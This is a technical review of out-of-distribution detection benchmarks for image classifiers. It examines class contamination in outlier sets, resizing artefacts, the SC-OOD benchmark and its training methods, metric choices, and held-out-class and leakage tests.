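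If hidden ID images score like ordinary ones, the FPR@95 threshold accepts 95% of them too. Yang and colleagues counted 1,207 images of CIFAR-10 classes among 10,000 from Tiny-ImageNet, which makes c 12.07%. A detector that perfectly separated the ten known classes from everything else would have a true FPR of zero, but its measured FPR on this benchmark would be 0.1207 × 95%, or about 11.5%.

AUROC has a similar limit. A random CIFAR-10 image would outscore a genuine outlier every time but a hidden ID image only half the time. The measured AUROC would therefore be 0.8793 × 100% + 0.1207 × 50%, or about 94.0%.

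With the original Tiny-ImageNet test images as outliers, ODIN had an FPR@95 of 0.46% and an AUROC of 99.8%, far better than a perfect detector of new classes could do. At that FPR, ODIN accepted 46 of the 10,000 images. Even if all 46 were hidden ID images, ODIN accepted less than 4% of the hidden ID images, compared with 95% of the ordinary ID images. Both groups show the same ten classes, so ODIN's score must have depended on something other than class.

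This conclusion holds even if the equal-scores assumption is not exactly true. A hidden ID image might legitimately score lower, for instance because the dog is small or partly out of view. But if a detector accepted only half of the hidden images, its FPR@95 would still be at least 6.0%, thirteen times ODIN's.

The size of c is also slightly uncertain. Yang and colleagues counted known classes in Tiny-ImageNet's validation images, which have public labels, whereas the 0.46% comes from the test images. Both sets cover the same 200 classes, so the shares should be similar. The paper's introduction also gives the share as "around 15%", without explaining the difference from the count of 1,207. With a share of 15%, a detector that sorts images only by class could reach an FPR@95 no lower than 14.3% and an AUROC no higher than 92.5%, which would make ODIN's result even harder to explain by class.

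### Cues that have nothing to do with class

Ahmed and Courville showed that a detector can do well on such tests without any information about shapes or objects. They fitted a mixture of three bell curves to the pixel values of CIFAR-10 images in each colour channel, then scored each test image by how probable its pixel values were under that model.

They measured average precision, an estimate of AUPR. Random scores would give about 50% here. The pixel model reached 99.0% on shrunken Tiny-ImageNet images, 96.8% on cropped ones, 99.8% on shrunken LSUN scenes and 99.2% on iSUN.

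The pixel model failed only on cropped LSUN images, where it scored 58.1%. Most of these are patches of nearly uniform colour and texture, so their pixel values fall well within CIFAR-10's range. But they also contain few edges, and a score based only on edge strength reached about 87.5%. Pixel values could usually identify the dataset an image came from, but they were almost no help in identifying its class. When Ahmed and Courville held out one CIFAR-10 class at a time as the outliers, the pixel model's average precision was 11.2%, barely above the 10% expected by chance.

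The way researchers prepared the outliers partly explains this. Liang and colleagues had shrunk many of theirs to CIFAR's size, which requires a rule for computing the new pixels. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies one original pixel for each new one, which leaves images jagged and grainy. Bilinear interpolation uses a weighted average of neighbouring pixels, which gives smoother images. Yang and colleagues found that the well-known benchmarks had used nearest-neighbour interpolation, so the ID images were smooth and the OOD images were grainy.

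*CSI* (2020), which proposed a detector based on comparing altered copies of images, had already traced artificial noise in the shrunken LSUN and ImageNet sets to faulty image operations. A simple measure of smoothness was enough to find many of the outliers. The paper introduced corrected sets, LSUN (FIX) and ImageNet (FIX), and excluded four classes that overlap with CIFAR-10 from ImageNet (FIX). *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2021) also describes unintended artefacts in the shrunken sets and notes the corrected versions.

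*Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) isolates how much a detector gains from the artefacts by shrinking the same 10,000 LSUN images in four ways. Only the interpolation changes, so any difference in a detector's result comes from image processing. The table gives FPR@95 for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Detector | Nearest-neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic | Lanczos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
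| MSP | 41.5% | 47.8% | 45.5% | 45.3% |
| Energy | 28.6% | 34.5% | 33.0% | 32.0% |
| Gram matrices | 1.8% | 46.2% | 49.0% | 46.3% |
| Anchoring | 7.1% | 13.0% | 13.9% | 14.3% |

The Gram-matrix detector compares correlations between features inside the network with those it recorded on training images. With nearest-neighbour interpolation, it looks almost perfect. With the three smoother methods, it is no better than MSP, the simplest baseline, and clearly worse than the energy score, so relying on the first column would lead to choosing the wrong detector.

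The other detectors are also affected. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, the energy score's FPR@95 rose from 52.4% with nearest-neighbour interpolation to 84.9% with bilinear. Researchers still use the shrunken sets. For example, *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) follows earlier work in testing on resized LSUN and iSUN images. Readers of such results need to know which files the researchers used, because "LSUN, resized" can refer to an easy test or a hard one.

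### The SC-OOD benchmarks

Yang and colleagues' replacement, SC-OOD ("semantically coherent out-of-distribution detection"), has one benchmark for CIFAR-10 classifiers and one for CIFAR-100 classifiers. To build them, Yang and colleagues switched to bilinear interpolation and then re-sorted the images in two steps.

**Class matching** compares the datasets' class lists. Three Tiny-ImageNet classes (tabby, Egyptian and Persian cats) match CIFAR-10's "cat", and six dog breeds match "dog". All images in a matched class count as in-distribution (ID). Tiny-ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so the six dog breeds alone add 300 ID images.

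**Image-level filtering** checks the images in the remaining classes for known objects. A photograph filed under "bucket" may show a dog sitting in the bucket, which comparing class names would not reveal. Yang and colleagues say such images require manual filtering, but they do not report how many people checked each image or how often the checkers agreed.

The table shows how many images in each source became ID. The last two columns use the contamination formula to give the FPR@95 that a perfect detector of new classes would have received on each source if all the images had remained labeled as outliers.

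| Source | Images | ID for CIFAR-10 | ID for CIFAR-100 | Lowest honest FPR@95, CIFAR-10 | Lowest honest FPR@95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 5,640 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| SVHN | 26,032 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| The other CIFAR dataset | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10,000 | 1,207 | 2,502 | 11.5% | 23.8% |
| LSUN | 10,000 | 2 | 2,429 | 0.02% | 23.1% |
| Places365 | 36,500 | 1,305 | 2,727 | 3.4% | 7.1% |

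LSUN shows that contamination depends on both datasets in the pair. Its scenes contain almost none of CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, but CIFAR-100 has classes for bridges and several kinds of furniture, which are common in photographs of places and rooms.

### How far results fell, and why

Yang and colleagues tested three published detectors on the new Tiny-ImageNet split: ODIN, the energy score and maximum classifier discrepancy (MCD). MCD gives a network two output layers and trains them to disagree on a set of unlabelled outliers. All three detectors had scored almost perfectly before the images were sorted by meaning. On the new split, AUROC was 88.8% for ODIN, 90.4% for energy and 88.9% for MCD, and FPR@95 was above 50% for all three.

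Yang and colleagues conclude that existing detectors are extremely sensitive to low-level differences between sources and ignore what images show. Their appendix allows a more precise reading, because it records FPR@95 after each change to the benchmark:

| Detector | Original test images | Validation images, nearest-neighbour | Validation images, bilinear | Re-sorted by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
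| ODIN | 0.46% | 14.3% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Energy | 1.56% | 22.8% | 45.6% | 50.6% |
| MCD | 0.01% | 59.1% | 61.5% | 68.6% |

Re-sorting by class, the step that gives the benchmark its name, added only 5 to 7 percentage points. It changed AUROC by at most half a point, slightly improving it for ODIN and energy. Most of ODIN's decline came from the smoother resizing. The drop is therefore good evidence that detectors relied on image artefacts, but much weaker evidence about the harm done by misplaced images of dogs and cats.

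The jump between the first two columns is harder to interpret. Test and validation images cover the same classes, so swapping them should have made little difference, yet MCD went from 0.01% to 59.1%. Yang and colleagues note the change without explaining it. Perhaps the shared test files contained the noise that *CSI* describes and the newly prepared validation images did not.

FPR@95 rose for every detector, as the last column shows. Re-sorting moves hidden ID images from the outlier set to the ID set, which should reduce FPR@95 if they score like CIFAR-10 images. If they score lower, the threshold has to drop to accept 95% of the enlarged ID set, which can raise FPR@95. The moved images must therefore have scored lower than CIFAR-10 images of the same classes.

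This casts doubt on the paper's repeated claim that the covariate shift between the two sources is negligible. The paper's accuracy figures also suggest that the shift is not negligible. A plain classifier labelled 95.02% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 92.54% after the 1,207 Tiny-ImageNet images were added. That means about 10,371 correct answers in the enlarged set and 9,502 in the original, so the classifier was right on about 869 of the added images, or 72%. The same calculation for CIFAR-100 gives 41% on the added Tiny-ImageNet images, compared with 77% on the original CIFAR-100 test images.

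Some of that shortfall may come from images where the known object is not the main subject. The shortfall is still large enough that a detector might reasonably give the moved images lower scores, particularly under the failure-detection definition.

### Training on unsorted images

Yang and colleagues also applied semantic coherence to training. Outlier exposure needs a large auxiliary set of outliers, but a set collected from the web inevitably includes images of known classes, and removing them by hand takes a lot of work. If these images are left in, the classifier learns to give low-confidence predictions for some images it should recognise, such as dogs.

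Their method, unsupervised dual grouping (UDG), tries to find the known classes automatically. It uses labelled CIFAR images together with the unlabelled Tiny-ImageNet training set. In each pass over the data, called an epoch, it does the following:

1. The network computes features for all images, labelled and unlabelled, and an algorithm called k-means sorts them into groups of images with similar features. There are 1,000 groups for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for CIFAR-100.
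2. For each group k and known class y, UDG computes the group's purity: γ(k, y) = (images in group k with label y) / (all images in group k).
3. If the purity exceeds 0.8, every unlabelled image in the group receives the label y and joins the classifier's training data.
4. The remaining unlabelled images serve as outliers, on which the network learns to give uniform probabilities.
5. A second output layer learns to predict each image's group, which is meant to improve the features.

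Suppose a group contains 130 labelled cats, 10 labelled dogs and 15 unlabelled images. Its purity for "cat" is 130/155, or 84%, so UDG labels all 15 unlabelled images as cats. With 40 unlabelled images, the purity would be 130/180, or 72%, and UDG would label none of them as cats. UDG starts each epoch from the original labelled set, so it can undo a wrong label in a later epoch.

In the ablation, Yang and colleagues added the parts separately and got these results for CIFAR-10. FPR@95 is the mean over the six outlier sources, and accuracy is on the CIFAR-10 test set.

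| Training | FPR@95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 58.27% | 94.94% |
| With outlier exposure | 50.53% | 91.87% |
| With outlier exposure and group prediction | 51.41% | 90.70% |
| With outlier exposure and filtering (steps 2–3) | 40.93% | 92.34% |
| Full UDG | 36.22% | 92.94% |

Filtering accounts for most of the improvement over outlier exposure, and group prediction helps only when combined with filtering. UDG recovers some of the accuracy that outlier exposure loses, but it remains two points below the plain classifier. The improvement is smaller on CIFAR-100, a drop from 80.06% to 75.45%.

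It is less clear that UDG works by recognising known classes in a new source. Its largest improvement over outlier exposure is on Textures, which contains no known classes. FPR@95 fell from 51.2% to 20.4% there, but only from 59.0% to 50.2% on Tiny-ImageNet, where sorting by meaning matters most. Filtering also did not make the network better at recognising the moved Tiny-ImageNet images. By the accuracy calculation used above, UDG and ordinary outlier exposure both classify about 68% of them correctly, compared with 72% for the plain classifier.

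Lu, Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023). They found that UDG correctly labels fewer than 1% of the hidden ID images in each epoch. The purity rule makes such a low rate more likely. In the first epoch, unlabelled images count towards a group's size but not towards any class, so a group cannot pass if more than a fifth of its images are unlabelled. If the network puts Tiny-ImageNet dogs into groups of their own, they stay among the outliers.

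Lu and colleagues also saw that the features of Tiny-ImageNet dogs and CIFAR-10 dogs lie at quite different distances from the class mean. The two groups' energy scores are much more alike, and the same is true for cars and for birds. The team therefore replaced k-means with an energy-based method.

Optimal transport is the problem of moving material from one arrangement to another as efficiently as possible. Here the images are the material and the clusters are the destinations, and each cluster must receive an equal share. Images with high energy scores carry more weight and tend to go to a single cluster, while images with low scores spread over many. UDG's purity rule then determines which unlabelled images become ID. Lu and colleagues also train the network to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image.

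At test time they use a modified energy score:

T-energy(x) = T × log(exp(l₁/T) + … + exp(lₙ/T))

With temperature T = 1, this is the ordinary energy score. As T grows, the highest logit dominates less, and the ranking of images approaches a ranking by average logit.

Lu and colleagues' main result was an FPR@95 of 8.53% on the CIFAR-10 benchmark, compared with 36.22% for UDG. However, their method used T-energy as its score, while UDG used MSP. Switching UDG to T-energy, with no other change, lowered its FPR@95 to 21.57%, which removes more than half of the 27.69-point difference. With MSP, Lu and colleagues' method had an FPR@95 of 13.55%.

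In *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) reran Lu and colleagues' code and got 22.79% with MSP. On CIFAR-100, their rerun with MSP gave 76.90%, slightly worse than UDG. Lu and colleagues' reported 41.05% on CIFAR-100 depends on using T-energy. AUROC is nearly the same with either score, at 81.96% with MSP and 82.44% with T-energy, so the size of the advance depends heavily on the choice of metric.

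Peng and colleagues object that both earlier methods force every unlabelled image to be either ID or an outlier, which puts many mistakes into the training data. They instead leave images with intermediate energy scores out of training. An unlabelled image counts as ID if its score is above the 90th percentile of the labelled images' scores, and as an outlier if it is below the 30th percentile (the 10th for CIFAR-100). A second round of training then starts afresh with the selected images.

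This gave an FPR@95 of 13.06% with MSP and 7.60% with T-energy on CIFAR-10, and 60.37% and 32.74% on CIFAR-100. Without the third option, the CIFAR-10 figure with MSP rose to 20.49%. An unsuitable pair of percentile thresholds produced rates above 80%.

Comparisons between these papers need some caution because routine training choices can change FPR@95 by about as much as some of the proposed methods do. A plain ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 alone and scored with MSP has an FPR@95 of 58.27% in Yang and colleagues' paper and 46.03% in Peng and colleagues' later paper, which used 200 training epochs instead of 100 and different batch sizes.

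All of these methods also train on Tiny-ImageNet and use it as one of the six test sources. The network has already trained on unlabelled images from the outlier classes in that test, so it is not a test of unfamiliar outliers.

The anchoring method in *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* matches UDG without any outliers in training. It gives the network a randomly chosen reference image and the difference between that image and the input. Predictions for a familiar image should be nearly the same whichever reference is used, so disagreement suggests an outlier. The method reached 36.82% on the CIFAR-10 benchmark, level with UDG, and 70.34% on CIFAR-100, five points better than UDG.

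### Moving the matched images or deleting them

SC-OOD moves ID images hidden in the OOD datasets into the ID set. *OpenOOD*, the 2022 code library by Yang and colleagues, uses the same lists of images but deletes them. Both stop unfairly penalizing a detector for accepting a dog image from Tiny-ImageNet, but only SC-OOD penalizes a detector that rejects such images because of the dataset they came from.

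Two hypothetical detectors illustrate the difference. The "class-only" detector separates known from unknown classes perfectly and ignores the source. The "source-only" detector gives every CIFAR-10 image a higher score than every Tiny-ImageNet image and ranks images from the same source at random.

| Treatment of the 1,207 images | Class-only: FPR@95 / AUROC | Source-only: FPR@95 / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
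| Left among the outliers | 11.5% / 94.0% | 0% / 100% |
| Deleted | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Moved to the ID set | 0% / 100% | 53.6% / 94.6% |

The bottom-right entry can be calculated from the image counts. The enlarged ID set has 11,207 images, so the threshold must accept 10,647 of them. The source-only detector accepts the 10,000 from CIFAR-10 first, then 647 (53.6%) of the 1,207 from Tiny-ImageNet. It ranks Tiny-ImageNet images at random, so it accepts the same percentage of the outliers. Its AUROC is (10,000 + 0.5 × 1,207)/11,207, or 94.6%.

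After deletion, every remaining Tiny-ImageNet image is an outlier, so a detector can get a perfect result just by recognising the source. If the images are moved instead, this shortcut no longer gives a good FPR@95, but its AUROC falls only to 94.6%, which is higher than any of the three detectors in Yang and colleagues' test achieved. Those detectors' FPR@95 of 50.6% to 68.6% is close to what recognising the source alone would give. This does not prove that they relied on the source, because a mediocre detector of new classes could get similar figures. A benchmark can distinguish these cases by also reporting what share of the moved images a detector accepts. Neither the SC-OOD results nor a single average over six sources shows this share.

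Deleting outlier images that show known classes is practical because the ID set stays the same for every outlier source and the benchmark builder does not have to decide whether a dog in the background makes a picture ID. Deletion suits new-class detection. Moving the images to the ID set is closer to full-spectrum evaluation, because a detector must then accept known classes from another source. This makes more sense for a classifier whose users have many different cameras.

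Deleting images from an outlier set when they overlap in meaning with the ID data has become the usual practice, and the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends it. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) follows *OpenOOD*'s procedure, but it gives the number of images removed from Tiny-ImageNet as 1,203 instead of 1,207 and describes them as duplicates of CIFAR images. The removed images share classes with CIFAR-10 but are not copies of its images, so a search for duplicate files would not find them.

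The deletions may also be incomplete. SC-OOD found 2,727 images of CIFAR-100 classes in Places365, but *OpenOOD* lists only 1,305 deletions from Places365 for CIFAR-100, the same number as for CIFAR-10. If the files match the description, at least 1,422 images of known classes remain among the 35,195 supposed outliers. A perfect detector of new classes would then have an FPR@95 of at least 3.8%. *Exploiting Local Flatness* uses identical far-OOD sets for the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers, so this problem may have persisted into 2026.

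### Are CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 really disjoint?

SC-OOD and *OpenOOD* both keep all 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images as outliers for CIFAR-10, on the grounds that the two class lists do not overlap. But CIFAR-100 has a class called "pickup truck", and CIFAR-10 has one called "truck". CIFAR-10's official description limits "truck" to big trucks and excludes pickups from both of its vehicle classes, which makes them outliers. A person sorting the images without that description would probably call a pickup ID, because it is a truck in the ordinary sense of the word.

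Under the formula, pickups can change the scores only slightly. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so pickups are 1% of the outlier set. Accepting 95% of them would raise FPR@95 by about one percentage point and lower AUROC by half a point. That is too little to explain a large difference between detectors, but it could reverse the ranking of two that are nearly tied.

It may matter more that Yang and colleagues looked for known objects in individual Tiny-ImageNet images but checked only the class list for CIFAR-100. A CIFAR-100 picture of a road may well include a car. The same rule should apply to every source, and without checking individual CIFAR-100 images, nobody can tell how many contain known objects.

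### Differences between sources remain

Re-sorting corrects the labels without changing the images. Nearly all the outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier still come from other collections, with their own cameras, framing and compression. SVHN and Textures contributed no images to the ID set, so a detector could still identify all their images as outliers by source alone. SC-OOD defines the distribution by labels alone and assumes that the remaining differences in appearance are negligible. The 72% accuracy on moved images and Lu and colleagues' comparison of dog features are both evidence against that assumption.

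Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection...*, start from the opposite view, that detectors react more strongly to covariate shift than to semantic shift. They therefore take ID and outlier classes from a single dataset. For example, they use ImageNet's Dalmatians as ID and its Great Pyrenees dogs as outliers.

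## Taking outliers from the same source as the training images

A benchmark can avoid most differences between sources by taking its ID images and its outliers from one dataset, as the split between Dalmatians and Great Pyrenees does. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose one or more classes of a labelled dataset to withhold.
2. Train the classifier on the other classes, and fit the detector to images of those classes only.
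3. Test on new images from the whole dataset, counting the withheld classes as outliers.
4. Repeat with different withheld classes and average the results.

When outliers come from the same source as the training images, both groups share the same resizing, compression and collection method, so recognising the dataset no longer helps a detector. Backgrounds can still reveal an image's class, since airplanes often appear against the sky and frogs do not.

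The choice of classes determines how hard the test is. *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (2019) trained classifiers on half of the ImageNet-1K classes and used the other half as outliers. It treated this as the hardest of three tests; the other two used random noise and scenes from another dataset. Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022), in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, built three splits of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, the classifier learns 116 dog classes, and the outliers are 166 non-animal classes. In the second, it learns 30 classes of hunting dog, and the outliers are 55 classes of other four-legged animals, many of which also have fur. In the hardest, the 151 known classes and 164 outlier classes come from the same broad categories of animals, plants and objects.

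Each split also sets aside some classes as example outliers, for methods that train on them. Palechor and colleagues tested two such methods, which detected these classes well but did worse on outlier classes absent from training. This difference could not be seen in the SC-OOD results on Tiny-ImageNet, because that dataset was used for both training and testing.

### One class at a time

Ahmed and Courville wanted a test that resembles practical uses, such as flagging a possible new species. They assumed that outliers differ in class from the training images, that they are rare but important to catch, and that nobody has examples of them in advance. Their main test withholds each CIFAR-10 class in turn, which requires training ten classifiers. They did the same with STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10.

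For finer distinctions, they used five groups of ImageNet-1K classes: 12 classes of hound, 10 of car, 9 of colubrid snake, 6 of spider and 6 of fungus. They looked through the images before settling on these groups. Beetles seemed ideal, but they left beetles out because the classes for leaf beetles and ladybugs appeared to overlap.

They advise against a single fixed split, because its particular classes may happen to favour one method. Their own experiments illustrate the danger. They gave the network a second training task, predicting the orientation of rotated images, in the hope that it would learn about whole objects instead of local texture. The training loss was

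total loss = classification loss + λ × rotation loss

They tuned λ for classification accuracy, so the tuning used no outliers. The table shows average precision on CIFAR-10 with MSP as the score. Each figure is the mean of three training runs.

| Withheld class | Classification only | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 14.1% | 17.4% |
| Ship | 28.4% | 29.4% |
| Cat | 38.1% | 53.1% |
| Deer | 49.1% | 50.4% |
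| Mean of all ten classes | 34.9% | 40.2% |

The measured gain from rotation would be 15 points if a benchmark withheld only cats and one point if it withheld only ships.

Rotation also helped on STL-10, where the mean rose from 21.1% to 24.4%. The evidence is weaker for the fine-grained groups, where MSP gained 0.1 to 1.7 points, often about as much as results varied between runs. ODIN got slightly worse on hounds and cars.

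Ahmed and Courville also warn that a more accurate classifier is not necessarily a better detector. When they covered a random patch near the centre of each training image, CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 96.0% to 96.3%, but average precision fell from 34.9% to 34.4%. This drop is within the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence that covering patches harms detection.

Larger differences in accuracy do seem to matter. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy and AUROC on small datasets with withheld classes. Some of this correlation must come from pooling easy datasets with hard ones, but it was at least 0.99 among ResNets on ImageNet.

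### Average precision and rare outliers

With one CIFAR-10 class withheld, the test set has 9,000 ID images and 1,000 outliers. A detector that flags 90% of the outliers and 10% of the ID images flags 900 of each, so half of its alarms are false. AUROC does not reflect this proportion because, unlike precision, it does not depend on how common outliers are.

Ahmed and Courville consider AUROC too optimistic for this reason and report only average precision, with outliers as the positive class:

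average precision = sum over thresholds k of precisionₖ × (recallₖ − recallₖ₋₁)

*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for evaluating image analysis, makes a similar case. In one of its examples, the AUROC is 0.95 but the average precision is only 0.32.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general rule that average precision is better when positives are rare. Suppose a detector flags every image that looks at least as suspicious as a given outlier. Let F be the share of ID images it flags and A the share of all images it flags. They show that

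AUROC = 1 − average of F

AUPR = 1 − (share of ID images in the test) × average of F/A

where both averages run over the outliers. Dividing by A gives more weight to mistakes among the most suspicious images, because few images are flagged at that point. AUROC weights all mistakes equally.

On this argument, the choice of metric depends on which errors do more harm. Average precision suits an expert who has time to check only the most suspicious photographs. If missing an outlier is worse than raising a false alarm, the metric should stress the outliers that look least suspicious, and average precision gives these the least weight. Ahmed and Courville assume that catching outliers matters more than avoiding false alarms, which is a reason against using average precision, their metric. Their example of sending possible new species to an expert is a better reason to use it, provided the expert's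 time is limited.

Average precision also makes their five ImageNet groups hard to compare. MSP scored similarly on hounds (23.9%) and spiders (21.2%), but a random detector would score 8.3% on hounds and 16.7% on spiders, because there are twice as many hound classes. MSP was therefore far better than chance on hounds and only slightly better on spiders. The rarity of outliers here reflects the number of classes in each group, not how often new classes appear in practice.

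### Ranking outlier classes by distance in WordNet

Training a new classifier for every withheld class takes a lot of compute on a large dataset. Vaze and colleagues avoided this in the ImageNet part of their Semantic Shift Benchmark. It treats all 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes as known, so researchers can use existing classifiers, and it takes outliers from other classes in the wider ImageNet collection. ImageNet-1K is a subset of that collection, so the source is still roughly constant.

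The benchmark starts from ImageNet-21K-P, a processed version of ImageNet-21K with about 11,000 classes. For each candidate outlier class u, Vaze and colleagues added up its distances to all the known classes:

D(u) = sum over known classes k of d(u, k)

Here d(u, k) is the path length between classes u and k in the WordNet hierarchy. They sorted the candidates by D and selected 1,000 distant classes as the "Easy" set and 1,000 close ones as the "Hard" set, with 50,000 images in each.

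The sum is a questionable measure of difficulty, because one very similar known class may be enough to confuse a classifier. With four known classes, an outlier class at distances 2, 14, 14 and 14 has a sum of 44, and another at distance 8 from all four has a sum of 32. The second therefore ranks as harder, although the first is much closer to one of the known classes.

For the benchmark's three fine-grained parts, which cover birds, cars and aircraft, Vaze and colleagues instead compared each outlier class with its most similar known class. For birds, they used the dataset's 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. They described each species by how often each attribute appears in its pictures and calculated the similarity between these descriptions. For aircraft, a hard outlier is a different variant of a known family, and an easy one comes from a manufacturer with no aircraft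 among the known classes.

They prefer such datasets because a hundred known bird species make it fairly clear that "new class" means "new species". They also tried a million random choices of the known species and kept the one with the hardest outliers. This makes the test demanding, but the result is the kind of single fixed split that Ahmed and Courville warn about.

On ImageNet, using the largest logit as the score gave an AUROC of 78.7% on the Easy set and 72.8% on the Hard set. Increasing the number of randomly chosen outlier classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points. The choice of outlier classes therefore matters much more than their number. The Hard set is SSB-hard, which the earlier probe experiment also used, so known objects in its images also contribute to the lower AUROC.

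*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) argues against using all of ImageNet-1K as known classes because doing so leaves no example outliers for methods that train on them, rules out large differences between known and unknown classes, and makes methods that retrain the classifier computationally demanding to test.

### Choosing outliers by their difficulty for one model

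WordNet distance is the same for every classifier, but classifiers make different mistakes. ImageNet-O, an earlier outlier set, consists of images that a ResNet-50 had trouble rejecting. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, tested 525 models and found that ResNet-50 did worst on it. ImageNet-O mostly measures how much a model resembles ResNet-50.

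Their alternative builds a separate test for each combination of classifier and detector score:

1. Remove the ImageNet-1K classes from ImageNet-21K, along with their ancestors and descendants in WordNet, duplicate classes, and pairs that usually appear together, such as pool balls and pool tables.
2. Take 200 images from each remaining class, 150 for estimating difficulty and 50 for testing.
3. Compute the average detector score on the 150 images. A higher average means that the class looks more in-distribution and is presumably harder to reject.
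4. Sort the classes by this average and form every possible group of 1,000 neighbouring classes.
5. Pick 11 of these groups, from the easiest (level 0) to the hardest (level 10), at equal steps through the sorted list.

Galil and colleagues keep lookalike classes in the test by default because an expert can tell them from the known classes, but users can choose to remove them. The viceroy butterfly, for example, differs from the monarch, a known class, by a black line across the hindwing, and every model tested labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

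Averaging results across the levels would hide differences between them. For one large vision transformer, replacing MSP with ODIN improved AUROC by 0.4% at level 0 and by 9% at level 10, so someone who expects only obvious outliers would have little reason to switch. Model rankings were almost identical at levels 5 and 6, with a correlation of 0.99, but the correlation between levels 0 and 10 was only 0.38.

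Tailoring the test to each model means that two models are no longer tested on the same images. Most outlier classes appeared at every level for at least one model, so "level 10" can contain quite different images for different models. One model might get a higher AUROC than another at this level because it detects outliers better or because its hardest classes are easier than the other model's.

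Galil and colleagues argue that models can still be compared at the extremes. If model A does better on its hardest group than model B does on its own hardest group, A should also beat B on B's hardest group, because no group is harder for A than its own hardest. The two models would then be compared on the same images.

This argument holds only if the level-10 group has the lowest AUROC of any group, but the framework sorts classes by average score, which can give a different order. Suppose all ID images score between 0.90 and 0.99. One outlier class always scores 0.85, and another scores 1.00 on half of its images and 0.20 on the rest. The first class counts as harder because its average is higher, 0.85 against 0.60. Yet its AUROC is 100%, since all its images score below all the ID images, while the second class has an AUROC of 50%. Taking the logarithm of every score could also change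 the order of the classes without changing the detector's decisions.

Sorting classes by their own AUROC would fix the argument, apart from estimation error, because every class supplies 50 test images and a group's AUROC is therefore the average of its classes' AUROCs. Even then, the comparison would work only for the hardest and easiest groups. A tailored test is most useful for finding the weaknesses of a classifier that someone already plans to use, while a common set of images is better for choosing between classifiers.

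### When a withheld class stays in the fitting data

The second step of the procedure requires the withheld class to be absent from both the classifier's training images and the data used to fit the detector. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a document benchmark that broke this rule. It used memos as outliers, although the classifier's training data and the detector's fitting data both included memos.

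The detector under test switches off parts of the network in 25 ways, records how its output changes, and applies the Mahalanobis distance to those measurements. Its AUROC was 32.6%, far worse than guessing. Balachandran then deleted the memos, retrained the classifier and refitted the detectors. The table shows means over five training runs.

| Detector | Memos left in | Memos removed, classifier retrained |
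|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis on the network's responses | 32.6% | 91.1% |
| Mahalanobis on ordinary features | 55.5% | 93.7% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 63.4% | 92.4% |

The detector correctly scored the memos as familiar, but the benchmark counted this as a failure. Familiarity alone would give an AUROC of about 50%, since memos would score like the other known documents. The AUROC was probably lower because the detector fits one cloud to all the classes, so a class near the middle scores as more typical than average. Tests that deliberately leaked CIFAR-10 images fit this explanation. For a ResNet-50, the better of two detectors had an AUROC between 25% and 78% on five leaked classes, with a mean of 50%.

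A low AUROC does not prove a leak. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) withheld classes correctly and fitted three detectors that used no class labels. On raw CIFAR-10 pixels, AUROC was below 50% in 43% of cases, compared with 3% for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing. In data like CIFAR-10 pixels, a withheld class can lie among the known ones, and some known images are more unusual than the outliers. Reversing the score does not help, because the better direction depends on which class is withheld. Features from a trained classifier usually separate classes much better than pixels do, so the 43% rate does not apply to post-hoc detectors.

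### A warning sign and its limits

Balachandran proposes a test that does not require retraining the classifier. A simple linear model is trained with labels to separate the supposed outliers from the ID images. It is a warning sign if this model reaches an AUROC of at least 95% but both ordinary detectors, Mahalanobis and k-nearest neighbours, stay below 65%. The reasoning is that a class the network trained on is easy to separate with labels, but a detector fitted to that class will not flag it as unusual.

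The thresholds come from the document leak, but most of the validation uses images:

| Evidence | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original leak, corrected by retraining | Documents | AUROC rose from 32.6% to 91.1% |
| Deliberate leaks | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images | Sign appeared in 18 of 20 |
| Clean settings | CIFAR classifiers with CIFAR, house-number and texture images | Sign absent in 31 of 32 |
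| Audit of standard dataset pairs | Images | Sign appeared in 1 of 24 |
| Further audit of clean settings | Text and documents | Sign absent in all 11 |

Both missed leaks involved CIFAR-10's cats, on two different types of network. The false alarm in the clean settings came from a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 images as outliers, a hard pair with no leak. The same pair caused the only alarm in the audit. All the image results come from four trained networks, so the settings are not independent. Even for the leak that inspired it, the sign appeared in only two of the five training runs on the ordinary features Balachandran recommends for the test.

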